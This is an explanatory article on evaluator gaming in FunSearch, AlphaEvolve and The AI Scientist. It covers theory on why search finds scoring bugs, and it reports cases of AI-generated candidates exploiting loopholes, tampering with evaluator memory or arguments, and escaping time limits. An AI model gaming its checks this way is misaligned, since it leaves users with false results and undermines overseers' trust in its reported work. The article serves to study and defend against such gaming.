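# Evaluator gaming in automated discovery systems: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and The AI Scientist

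## How automated discovery systems work and what gaming the evaluator means

In an automated discovery system, a large language model proposes programs or experiments and an automatic scorer ranks the results. People use these systems to search for new mathematical objects, speed up existing code and, more recently, carry out small research projects from first idea to finished paper. Much of the public evidence about them concerns Google DeepMind's FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, and The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university partners.

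The scorer is usually called the evaluator. A language model writes many programs that look right but aren't, and the evaluator discards most of them so that a human doesn't have to. But the evaluator is itself code, or sometimes another language model, and it can make mistakes. Nothing else in the system distinguishes a program that deserves its score from one that exploits a scoring mistake.

Evaluator gaming means raising the score, or escaping a limit on the run, without doing the intended work. It is a special case of reward hacking, which in machine learning means scoring well on a reward while defeating its purpose. Reward hacking is also a concern in general-purpose AI agents, which use tools to do many kinds of tasks. Discovery systems are simpler than those agents and easier to inspect, so they could serve as a small-scale model of how the agents will behave. Whether they can depends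 first on how they are built.

### The common loop

The user supplies an evaluator and a starting program, which can be trivial. From there an evolutionary system such as FunSearch or AlphaEvolve repeats the same few steps, sometimes for days:

1. It picks one or more good programs out of a database.
2. It pastes them into a prompt and asks a language model for a better version. This new version is a candidate.
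3. The evaluator runs the candidate and returns a score.
4. If the candidate ran properly, it goes into the database with its score. A high score makes it more likely to turn up in a later prompt.

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) gives the whole loop in six lines of pseudocode. The idea comes from evolutionary computing, where the database is a population, edits are mutations and the score determines which candidates survive. A lineage is a chain of candidates, each an edit of an earlier one. Good ideas accumulate along a lineage, as do tricks that inflate the score. Once a candidate has inflated its score, later prompts can show its code to the model as an example of success.

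The language model in this loop is frozen, so its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change during the search. Only the stored programs improve, and wiping the database would erase all progress. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, uses the reward to change the model itself.

### FunSearch and the cap set problem

FunSearch, the earliest of the three systems, constrains the model the most. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies it to several problems, the best known of which is the cap set problem.

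A cap set is a collection of vectors of length *n*, with entries 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to the zero vector. The vectors are added entry by entry modulo 3, so 2 + 2 gives 1. Geometrically, no three points in a cap set lie on a line. For *n* = 2 there are nine vectors, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Including (2,2) as well would mean it was no longer a cap set, because (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) is the zero vector. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each *n*. Mathematicians know the exact answer only up to *n* = 6, and for *n* = 8 there are around 3 to the power 1,600 possibilities, too many to try one by one.

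To find cap sets, FunSearch uses a fixed program, the skeleton, that builds a set greedily. The skeleton starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not break the cap set rule. The model writes only the priority function, which takes a vector and returns a number. In the first version, this function returns the same constant for every vector. The evaluator's score is the size of the resulting set.

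Each prompt contains two earlier priority functions, named "priority_v0" and "priority_v1", with the lower-scoring one first. The header of an empty "priority_v2" follows, and the model fills in the body. FunSearch discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limit or produces invalid output. It also splits the population into separate groups, called islands, so that one mediocre idea cannot take over the whole population. Every four hours it empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. The model was Codey, a Google model for writing code, and the published results took on the order of a million samples.

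In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large. Checking the answer is far easier than finding it, because 512 vectors contain about 22 million triples and a computer can go through them all. The skeleton also never adds a vector that breaks the rule, so a bad priority function produces a cap set that is small but still valid.

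That safety comes from the problem more than from FunSearch. The same paper also covers online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and a program must fit them into as few bins as possible. The evaluator could not score a packing rule on every possible sequence of items, so it used a sample of generated sequences, which gives only an estimate of how well the rule performs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore also tested the rule on held-out data, which the search never saw. On the largest of four standard benchmark sets, their rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for the common "best fit" rule.

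### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, uses the same loop but relaxes almost all of FunSearch's other limits. FunSearch evolves one Python function of perhaps 10 to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can evolve an entire file of hundreds of lines in any programming language. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models, needs thousands of samples rather than millions, and can spend hours evaluating a single candidate.

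The user puts special comments at the start and end of each block of code that the model may edit. Everything outside these blocks stays fixed. The model replies with search-and-replace edits. The evaluator is a function written by the user that runs the candidate and returns one or more numbers for the system to maximise. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematicians who worked with AlphaEvolve, a user has to provide a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify. The study also reports that one experiment can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long, and no user reads them all.

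How exact the evaluator is depends on the problem. In a search for large graphs with some property, the evaluator can test each graph for the property and return its size. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for ways of multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications, a search that uses decimal numbers and can produce a method that is only approximately correct. Their evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number before checking the result, so that only an exact method could pass. Some conditions can't be checked exactly by simple means, such as whether a function is never negative, because a program that samples the function can test only some of its infinitely many points. Users can also add scores from a second language model for qualities that are hard to put into code, such as simplicity.

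In mathematics, AlphaEvolve often runs in what *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) calls search mode. Each candidate is a program that searches for a good object rather than constructing one directly. It starts from the best object found so far and must work within a fixed time limit, say 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. One compute-intensive call to the language model thus produces a program that can try many objects, using little compute on each.

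### The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist works on a different kind of task and has a much softer evaluator. The original version (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a template, a short program that trains a small machine-learning model. The language model proposes research ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and drops those that look too similar to existing papers. It then plans experiments and edits the template through a coding assistant called Aider. The system runs up to five experiments per idea, one after another. If an experiment crashes or takes too long, Aider receives the error message and can try up to four times to fix the problem. Finally, the model writes a paper from its notes and plots, and a reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-4o grades it using the guidelines of a large machine-learning conference. Each paper cost less than $15 to produce.

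*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that can work without a template. It writes its own starting code and explores a tree of experiments, running several at a time. A language model selects which experiments to follow up based on measured performance, how training went and the quality of the plots. Each experiment is limited to two hours with a template and one hour without.

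On conference papers from 2025, the automated reviewer had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones) of 66%, the same as human reviewers had in an earlier consistency experiment. But it would have accepted about 52% of the papers that the conference rejected, compared with 17% for the humans. It can be useful as a rough filter, but a high grade from it is weak evidence that a paper is sound.

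The model also influences what is measured. It is free to edit the experiment script, and Lu and colleagues (2024) report that it often adds metrics that were not in the template. They note that this freedom occasionally had unexpected results, including the time-limit episode that made the system widely known.

| System | What the model may edit | What scores the result | Is the scorer exact? | Do the model's weights change? |
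|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One short function | The user's evaluation code | Yes for cap sets; an estimate for bin packing | No |
| AlphaEvolve | Marked blocks, up to a whole file | The user's evaluation code, optionally with grades from a model | Depends on the problem | No |
| The AI Scientist | The experiment script, the plots and the paper | Metrics from the experiments, and language models that choose experiments and review the paper | No | No |

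### What the systems do in 2026

These systems are now in practical use. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's engineers regularly use AlphaEvolve to design its next generation of AI chips, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the Spanner database reduced one kind of unnecessary disk writing by 20%. AlphaEvolve also helped improve a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Beyer (2026) announced in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* that the product became available to every Google Cloud customer in July. Newer work adds formal verification, in which software checks a proof that a result is correct. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, combine it with teams of agents to improve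 algorithms for quantum computers.

The record in mathematics is easier for outsiders to check. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved slightly on the best known answer in 23 of them and matched it in 36. Many of these improvements are explicit mathematical objects that anyone can test, though AI systems of other designs have since settled much harder problems.

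One AlphaEvolve result went beyond setting a record and helped mathematicians recognise a structure. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) studied the orderings of *n* items, which mathematicians arrange in a network where some orderings lie above others. They asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of orderings with a large "d-invariant", which measures how complicated the region between the two is. An overnight search produced about 50 lines of Python. When *n* is a power of 2, the program simplified to about five lines, and the mathematicians saw that the region it described was a hypercube, the higher-dimensional version of a cube.

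They then proved that the pattern holds for every power of 2. For *n* = 2^*m*, the hypercube has dimension *m* × 2^(*m*−1), and no hypercube for that *n* can have more than twice that dimension. With 1,024 items, the dimension is 5,120, compared with 1,534 from the earlier general construction. AlphaEvolve had tested its program only on particular values of *n*, but the proof covers all powers of 2. It also doesn't rely on the evaluator, so a bug in the scoring code would not invalidate it.

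### Three types of evaluator gaming

The mathematicians had not asked for hypercubes, but the result was not gaming, because the orderings did have large d-invariants, as requested. Surprise alone is therefore a poor test of gaming. The test should be whether the candidate did the intended work, and judging that requires knowing what the user meant as well as what the evaluator measured.

Gaming comes in three types, according to where the candidate gets its advantage.

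*Loophole use* is gaming in which the output arrives by the permitted route but the evaluator scores it too highly. For example, a carelessly written evaluator for cap sets in two dimensions might take a list of vectors, check every triple of different vectors and return the length of the list as the score. If a candidate submits the four-vector set from above repeated a hundred times, without tampering with anything, every check passes and the score is 400, although only nine vectors exist.

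*Tampering* is gaming in which the candidate changes the evaluator, its data or its memory. Suppose the same evaluator shares a Python process with the candidate. Python lets running code replace functions elsewhere in the process, so the candidate replaces the checking function with one that always returns "valid". It can then submit all nine vectors and score 9, even though the set contains many lines.

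*Limit-breaking* is gaming in which the candidate changes or escapes a limit on time, computing power or storage. Suppose each candidate is a search program that is allowed to run for 100 seconds. One candidate starts a background process that keeps running after the time is up and saves its results to disk, where the candidate's descendants read them. The descendants score higher because they use the results of hours of computing, but the system wrongly attributes the higher scores to their code.

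Loophole use and tampering leave the user with a false score. Limit-breaking can still produce a good object, since a record cap set is still a record however long the search took. But it makes the comparison between programs invalid, which matters a great deal when the user wanted a fast program.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from AI research, separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. It describes these categories as somewhat overlapping. Tampering fits both, because a program that rewrites its evaluator breaks a constraint and inflates its score.

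There is no sharp line between exploiting a loophole and ordinary overfitting. Few people would call it cheating if a bin-packing rule did a little better on the sample than on new items. A program that stores the sample's answers seems more like cheating. Both would score lower on a held-out test than on the sample.

The design of a system affects which types of gaming can occur. AlphaEvolve cannot edit its evaluation function, but this does not by itself stop a candidate from interfering with the evaluator while both are running. To prevent that, the user has to isolate the evaluator, for example in a separate process that the candidate cannot reach. Neither measure prevents loophole use, where the evaluator works as written. Users have encountered such loopholes. Bäuerle and colleagues mention candidates that got a high score by returning an unexpected type of data, and Georgiev and colleagues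 write of a "cheating phenomenon". In The AI Scientist, the boundary between candidate and evaluator is weaker because the script that the model edits also produces the measurements.

Gaming the evaluator doesn't require a motive. A model can suggest an edit that happens to exploit a bug it has no representation of, and the loop will keep the edit because the score went up. The model can also identify the bug and write code to exploit it. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the model's written reasoning or comments in the code.

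### Semi-open systems and general agents

A chess program works in a closed world, where the rules define every legal move and what counts as a win. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are semi-open. The task and the scorer are fixed, but nobody can list in advance the code the model might write between the two markers, and much of that code could raise the score without being useful to the user. The AI Scientist is a borderline case because its review guidelines are fixed, but it picks its own research question and some of its own metrics.

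A general agent is a language model that uses tools to do many kinds of tasks, without a scorer built for each. Someone may ask it to repair a website and then to compare insurance policies. It may well have been trained with scorers, which may have shaped its habits, but in use it often has no score to raise.

There is some reason to think discovery systems show how general agents behave. The same families of models write the code in both, and a model that can spot a hole in an evaluator can presumably spot one in a test suite or a set of instructions. But the amount of search is very different. A general agent usually gets one or a few attempts at a task, while an AlphaEvolve run can produce tens of thousands of candidates and select the highest-scoring one. A trick that turns up once in ten thousand attempts could therefore be the candidate the run selects, even though it would hardly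 ever appear in a general agent's work.

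## Theory: why search finds an evaluator's mistakes

The more candidates a system tries, the more likely it is to find a rare way to exploit an error in the evaluator. Suppose each of *N* candidates independently has probability *p* of exploiting the error. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* = 1/10,000, a person who asks the model for one program has a 0.01% chance of getting an exploit. The chance of getting at least one rises to about 10% in a run of 1,000 candidates, about 63% in a run of 10,000, and above 99.99% in a run of 100,000. The formula doesn't require the model to know about the exploit or intend it.

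The formula treats candidates as independent, although each one is an edit of earlier ones. It still gives a lower bound if every new candidate has a probability of at least *p* of being the first exploit. Whether *p* is zero matters more. With FunSearch's cap set skeleton, *p* is zero for invalid sets, so no number of samples will produce that exploit.

Logged runs give an idea of how large *p* can be in practice. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) applied three evolutionary systems to a scheduling problem with 300 transactions and later re-ran the winning programs. In 3 of 120 runs, the winner had not scheduled every transaction. One winner scheduled only 3 of the 300 and scored five times the baseline. Each run had 200 candidates, so by the formula *p* was roughly 1 in 8,000, though three cases are too few for a precise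 rate. At that rate, a user who does forty runs and keeps the best program would get an exploit about 64% of the time. Each system had forty runs, and for two of the three systems the best program was an exploit.

### How one inflated score takes over

A program that exploits a mistake in the evaluator can spread because high scorers become parents of new candidates. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a typical set-up with five islands of at most five programs each. With probability 0.7, the system picks a parent from the top 20% of an island. The top 20% of five programs is one program, so the highest scorer is the parent of about 70% of new candidates on its island. Every 50 candidates, the system also copies the best programs to neighbouring islands. The islands form a ring, so an exploit can reach all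 five in two rounds of copying.

Unless an edit happens to remove the trick, the children of an exploit inherit its inflated score and fill more of the top places.

Honest programs have little chance of displacing exploits. According to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, sorts the programs in its database into cells by features such as complexity. A new program replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. Ishibashi and colleagues used a problem in which a program places 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 to maximize the sum of their radii. The best honest results were about 2.636, while some exploits scored more than 10^10, which no honest program can beat.

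Cells and islands slow the takeover, because programs without the exploit survive wherever it has not yet spread. But FunSearch chooses which islands to empty by ranking them on their best program, so an island with a hugely overrated program survives every reset and can supply the copy that restarts another island. In the worst scheduling run that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at the exploit's level.

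### The milder effect of noise

Scores can also be wrong by chance, without any gaming. A program's running time varies a little between measurements, and a random sample of bin-packing problems may happen to suit one rule. Selection favours candidates that were lucky in this way, so the winner's score usually overstates its quality.

Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the true value and the error are both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. The candidate's expected true value is then half its score, because the two parts have the same distribution and so contribute equally on average. A candidate that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2.

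Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. With both means at zero, it is

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the true value, the expected true value is 80% of the score. A higher score still means a higher expected true value, so the top candidate remains the best choice even though its true value is probably lower than its score. Measuring it again with independent error gives an unbiased estimate of its true value.

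Bugs produce a different kind of error, which is zero for nearly all programs and enormous for a few. Such an error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a large sum, usually only one of them is extreme. If only the error is heavy-tailed, a very high score is almost always due to error. The paper proves that in many cases the gain in true value shrinks to zero as optimisation gets stronger. In other cases, where the scoring error is less severe, the true value keeps growing.

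The circle problem is an easy case because geometry limits the true value. The total area of the circles can't exceed 1, which keeps the sum of the radii below 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues could therefore discard every score above 3 when they compared runs without other protection. An exploit that scored 2.7 would have passed this filter and looked like a record.

These formulas assume that the error is independent of the true value, which is doubtful for exploits. A program that gets its score from a bug doesn't have to solve the problem, so a large error may well come with a low true value.

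### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

The common form of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the noise effect just described. It occurs with every inexact measure, however carefully someone designs it.

*Extremal* Goodhart, which accounts for much loophole use, occurs when the score tracks the goal for ordinary candidates but not for extreme ones. For example, checking a function for negative values at a thousand points works well for most functions people would write down. But a search that rewards some other property may favour functions that dip below zero between those points, which would otherwise be rare.

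*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters students' test scores, which doesn't improve their learning. Tampering with an evaluator is the software equivalent.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. In a story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the second party finds and changes a factor that the rule-maker had overlooked or assumed to be constant. Limit-breaking fits this model well because the user assumed that computing time would be the same for every candidate, and the candidate changes it.

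The label "adversarial" fits only if the language model counts as a party with a goal, which the other three kinds do not require. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might not hold for stronger models.

### A formal definition of a hackable score

Goodhart's law describes a tendency. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define precisely when a score can mislead. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and *J*(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

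*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

In other words, the two functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If one function is the true goal and the other is the proxy that the system optimises, then some change of policy improves the proxy but makes the real result worse.

For a program evaluator, the policies are programs. The careless cap set evaluator from earlier returns the length of a list without checking for duplicates. A program that lists a four-vector cap set once scores 4, while one that lists a three-vector cap set a hundred times scores 300. The evaluator ranks the smaller set higher, so it is hackable. Repeating the four-vector set would also inflate the score, but comparing that program with the first would not meet the definition, because their sets are equally large.

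A proxy can leave things out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses the true order of two outcomes, though it produces ties. Counting only the attic does reverse the order, because that score ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

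Their main theorem is that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two functions is constant. The simplest version of the proof mixes a policy that is best under both functions with one that is worst under both, choosing the best one with some probability. Any other policy π then matches one mixture on the first function and one on the second. If these two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats π on one function and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. For an unhackable pair, the two mixtures must therefore be the same for every π, so the functions rank all policies alike.

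The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Program search can satisfy these conditions if writing a program is treated as a single action and program length is limited, since there are only finitely many programs up to a given length. Tampering can violate the condition on reward. If a candidate changes the evaluator's memory, the scores of later candidates depend on more than their own code, unless the state includes that memory.

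The assumption about mixtures fits less well, because a database stores individual programs. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove the opposite, that a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists as long as the policies don't all behave the same way. For example, an evaluator that checked cap sets correctly but rounded their sizes down to the nearest ten would lose detail but never reverse the order of two programs. The theorem doesn't show that the evaluator a user wrote is safe, and a set of programs hundreds of lines long contains a vast number of pairs that the evaluator could rank in the wrong order.

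The theory also compares average rewards, whereas a discovery run keeps the maximum. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) notes that in discovery a model can do very badly on average as long as it sets a new record once. By the same logic, a single exploit can determine the result of a run if it gets the highest score.

A hackable score also doesn't mean that hacking will happen, because the definition counts a pair of programs even if no search would find them. A less strict definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. For a discovery system, the reference could be the starting program. The score would then be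 hackable if the top-scoring program were worse than the starting one, which is closer to what a user cares about.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the possible policies or the optimisation. FunSearch limits the possible policies by letting the model write only one short function. AlphaEvolve searches a larger space of programs, which removes much of that protection.

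### What a language model adds to random mutation

Older evolutionary systems changed programs at random, and most of those changes were useless. Using a language model instead can lower or raise *p*. The model tends to write code that looks like a sensible solution, so it may be less likely than random mutation to produce an exploit that depends on a strange accident. But if it has access to the evaluator's code, or can predict how such code is usually written, it can write a program that targets a specific flaw. For example, the cap set evaluator only checks triples of different vectors, so a model with access to its code could easily submit duplicates.

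Ishibashi and colleagues found signs of this in the circle problem. Their coding agents worked in a folder that contained the evaluation code, and a second model reviewed every candidate for exploits. With OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex, the reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates in one configuration and 16.6% in another, but with the weaker gpt-5.1-codex-mini it flagged none. At 7.8%, a run will more likely than not contain an exploit within nine candidates. Few of the exploits were probably inherited, because the system barred flagged programs from becoming parents.

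The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one problem with two runs per configuration, and the reviewer was the weaker model, which may have made mistakes. The weaker model also produced fewer than 400 candidates under review. No exploits were found among them, but the true rate could still be almost 1%, and at that rate a run of 1,000 candidates would almost certainly include an exploit.

### Selecting programs and training weights

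The model in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve is frozen, so an exploit is stored only in the database of programs. In a fresh run, the model is as likely to write the exploit as it was before the search first found it.

Reinforcement learning makes the model itself more likely to produce output like the exploit. This increase in *p* lasts after training ends and may extend to other tasks with similar evaluators.

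Freezing the generating model's weights doesn't prevent a search from exploiting the evaluator, as Gao and colleagues showed in an experiment with written answers instead of programs. A large reward model (a model that grades answers) stood in for true quality, and smaller ones trained to imitate it served as the evaluator. One method generated *n* answers from a frozen model and kept the one with the highest score. The other used reinforcement learning to train the model on the same score. With both methods, true quality rose and then fell as optimisation continued.

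The gain in true quality followed these formulas:

- selection from a frozen model: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

The distance *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a method has shifted the distribution of answers from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the evaluator and the method. With selection, true quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain falls to zero. A larger evaluator had a smaller β, so it tolerated more optimisation.

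Simple selection moves slowly along this curve. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and only about 10 for 60,000. Evolutionary search doesn't have this limit, because it builds each prompt from earlier winners, which changes what the frozen model writes next. With the same number of samples, it can move much further from the model's ordinary output than one round of selection can.

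The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes reward hacking to three causes: a complicated goal is compressed into a simple score, that score is strongly optimised, and the model and evaluator adapt to each other during training. A discovery system with a frozen model and a fixed evaluator has only the first two. Wang and colleagues argue that mutual adaptation can teach a model to treat the evaluator as something to game, a claim that only evidence from trained models can test.

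Some newer systems train the model during the search. The method in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* updates the model's weights after each batch of scored attempts and returns the best result. This training could teach the model to repeat an exploit, but the user wants the result and doesn't need to keep the model afterwards.

A frozen model may already have learned to exploit evaluators, because developers often train models to write code by reinforcement learning against automatic tests. When the model writes an exploit during a run, researchers can't tell from the stored program alone whether the exploit came from that training or from the search.

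## Developers' reports from FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

### Two cases from before language models

Programs exploited their evaluators before language models existed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures, usually through random changes instead of a language model.

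GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software, gamed its evaluators in all three ways. It evolves versions of the faulty program, and those that pass more of the user's tests get more offspring. One faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which is never out of order (loophole use). In other experiments, the evaluator compared each program's output with the correct output, which it kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score, including those outside the deleting program's lineage (tampering). A third project limited the processor time each program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses no processor time (limit-breaking).

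The second case concerns digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete with one another. Charles Ofria wanted to study how they cope with high mutation rates, so he had to stop them from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them, so the test measured no replication and the system did not delete them.

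Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. That helped, but the organisms evolved to perform only some of the time the tasks that sped up their replication, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

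This was loophole use, because the test worked as written. Selection alone can explain the result, although Dharna and colleagues, who retell the story, write of the programs' "understanding of the test". The test removed the fast programs that replicated during it, leaving only fast programs that did not replicate during the test.

### Alex Novikov's account of FunSearch

Dharna and colleagues intended their collection as a sequel to the one by Lehman and colleagues. Besides the story of The AI Scientist's time limit, the sequel includes an account by Alex Novikov, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind FunSearch. Novikov thinks that asking a language model for code and judging the code by running it is particularly prone to reward hacking. He gives several examples that the team saw over time.

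Some candidates changed the arguments the evaluator passed to them, or global variables, which other parts of a program can also read. This is tampering if the evaluator later uses the changed data. Python passes a function the original list, not a copy. Suppose a bin-packing evaluator gives a candidate the list of item sizes and later uses the same list to check that no bin is too full. A candidate that sets every size to zero can put all the items in one bin and still pass the check.

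Other candidates used loopholes by returning the wrong type of data, such as complex numbers where the scoring code expected ordinary decimals. For example, an evaluator might reward a small sum of squares, which can't go below zero for ordinary numbers. But the square of the imaginary number *i* is −1, so a candidate that returns *i* could beat the best legitimate score if the scoring code doesn't reject it.

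Novikov also mentions outputs that triggered edge cases in the scoring code, such as vectors that were all the same. This is loophole use too, and the careless cap set evaluator described earlier has a similar flaw because it accepts repeated vectors. Some candidates guessed the names of functions in imported libraries. That isn't gaming in itself, since a programmer might do the same to find a useful routine, and Novikov doesn't say what the functions did.

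In one case, the evaluator compared a candidate's output with a correct answer stored in memory. A candidate found the answer's memory address and replaced the answer with one that was easier to produce. For instance, if the correct answer were 7,391, a candidate could overwrite it with 0 and then return 0. This is tampering, and isolating the evaluator would have prevented it.

Novikov doesn't say when these cases occurred, how often they occurred or how the team noticed them, and he doesn't name the task in the memory case. That task probably wasn't the cap set search, because the score there is the size of the set and there is no stored answer to match. He describes the models used for the cap set work as "very simple", but a run with a million samples can turn up a trick that a model would hardly ever write.

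The account also shows that FunSearch's restriction on what the model may write has limits, since even a short function can change global variables or write to memory. The cap set skeleton guarantees a valid set only if the priority function can't interfere with the skeleton while both are running. The published record doesn't depend on that guarantee, because anyone can check the 512 vectors with separate code.

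### AlphaEvolve's "cheating phenomenon"

Georgiev and colleagues use "cheating phenomenon" for cases in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the set-up of a mathematical problem instead of solving it. They name two sources of such flaws, which are evaluators that check a condition only at certain points when it must hold everywhere, and evaluators that rely on cheap language models, whose answers are unreliable.

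A simple example shows how a check at selected points can fail. Suppose the task is to find a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is never negative and has the lowest possible average. The right answer is the function that is zero everywhere. The evaluator computes the average exactly, but it checks the sign of the function only at the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Now consider

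*f*(*x*) = −*A* sin²(10π*x*), with *A* > 0.

At each of the eleven points, 10π*x* is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and the function passes. Between those points the function is negative, and its average is −*A*/2. If *A* is a million, the evaluator returns an average of −500,000.

Halving the grid spacing would catch this function, because its value at *x* = 0.05 is −*A*, but the same function with 20π in place of 10π would pass on the finer grid. A safer evaluator limits how steep the function can be. If the function changes by at most *L* per unit of *x* and the grid points are a distance *h* apart, then its value between grid points can be at most *Lh*/2 lower than at the nearest one. The evaluator can therefore require a value of at least *Lh*/2 at every grid point, which is 0.05 when *L* = 1 and *h* = 0.1. This evaluator rejects some valid functions, including the right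 answer, but it never accepts an invalid one.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into a similar flaw on the first problem they tried. They wanted a function that overlaps strongly with a copy of itself shifted by any amount between 0 and 1. The score was the smallest overlap divided by the square of the area under the function. Mathematicians had proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411, and the best known example reached about 0.37.

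The evaluator estimated the areas by numerical integration, which uses the function's values at a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and according to Georgiev and colleagues it "always eventually" proposed a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. For example, if a function has tall, narrow spikes, and the points used for the overlap fall on them but the points used for the area do not, the estimated ratio will be much too large.

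The team writes that it would now allow only bounded step functions with steps of fixed width. The area under such a function is a finite sum, so the evaluator does not need to estimate it. The same restriction worked well on related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved on the previous records.

Strict evaluators are often slower, however. For another problem, the team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded decimals and was known to be "leaky" with a slower one that used exact fractions. In a search for polynomials, the evaluator sampled each polynomial at points on a circle, and the team rechecked the results with more points after the search. A final check like this protects the published result but doesn't recover the computing time that the search may have used on exploits.

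The mathematician Terence Tao, a co-author of the paper, wrote in a blog post of 5 November 2025, *math discovery at scale*, that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding exploits in the team's verification code. In one experiment, the team was looking for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The evaluator accepted distances equal to within a tiny margin, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. If four corners lie within a billionth of a unit of each other, their distances from any fifth corner differ by at most a billionth.

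Lehman and colleagues describe an older case with the same structure. Researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it placed all the atoms at a single point, which the physicists' energy model didn't rule out.

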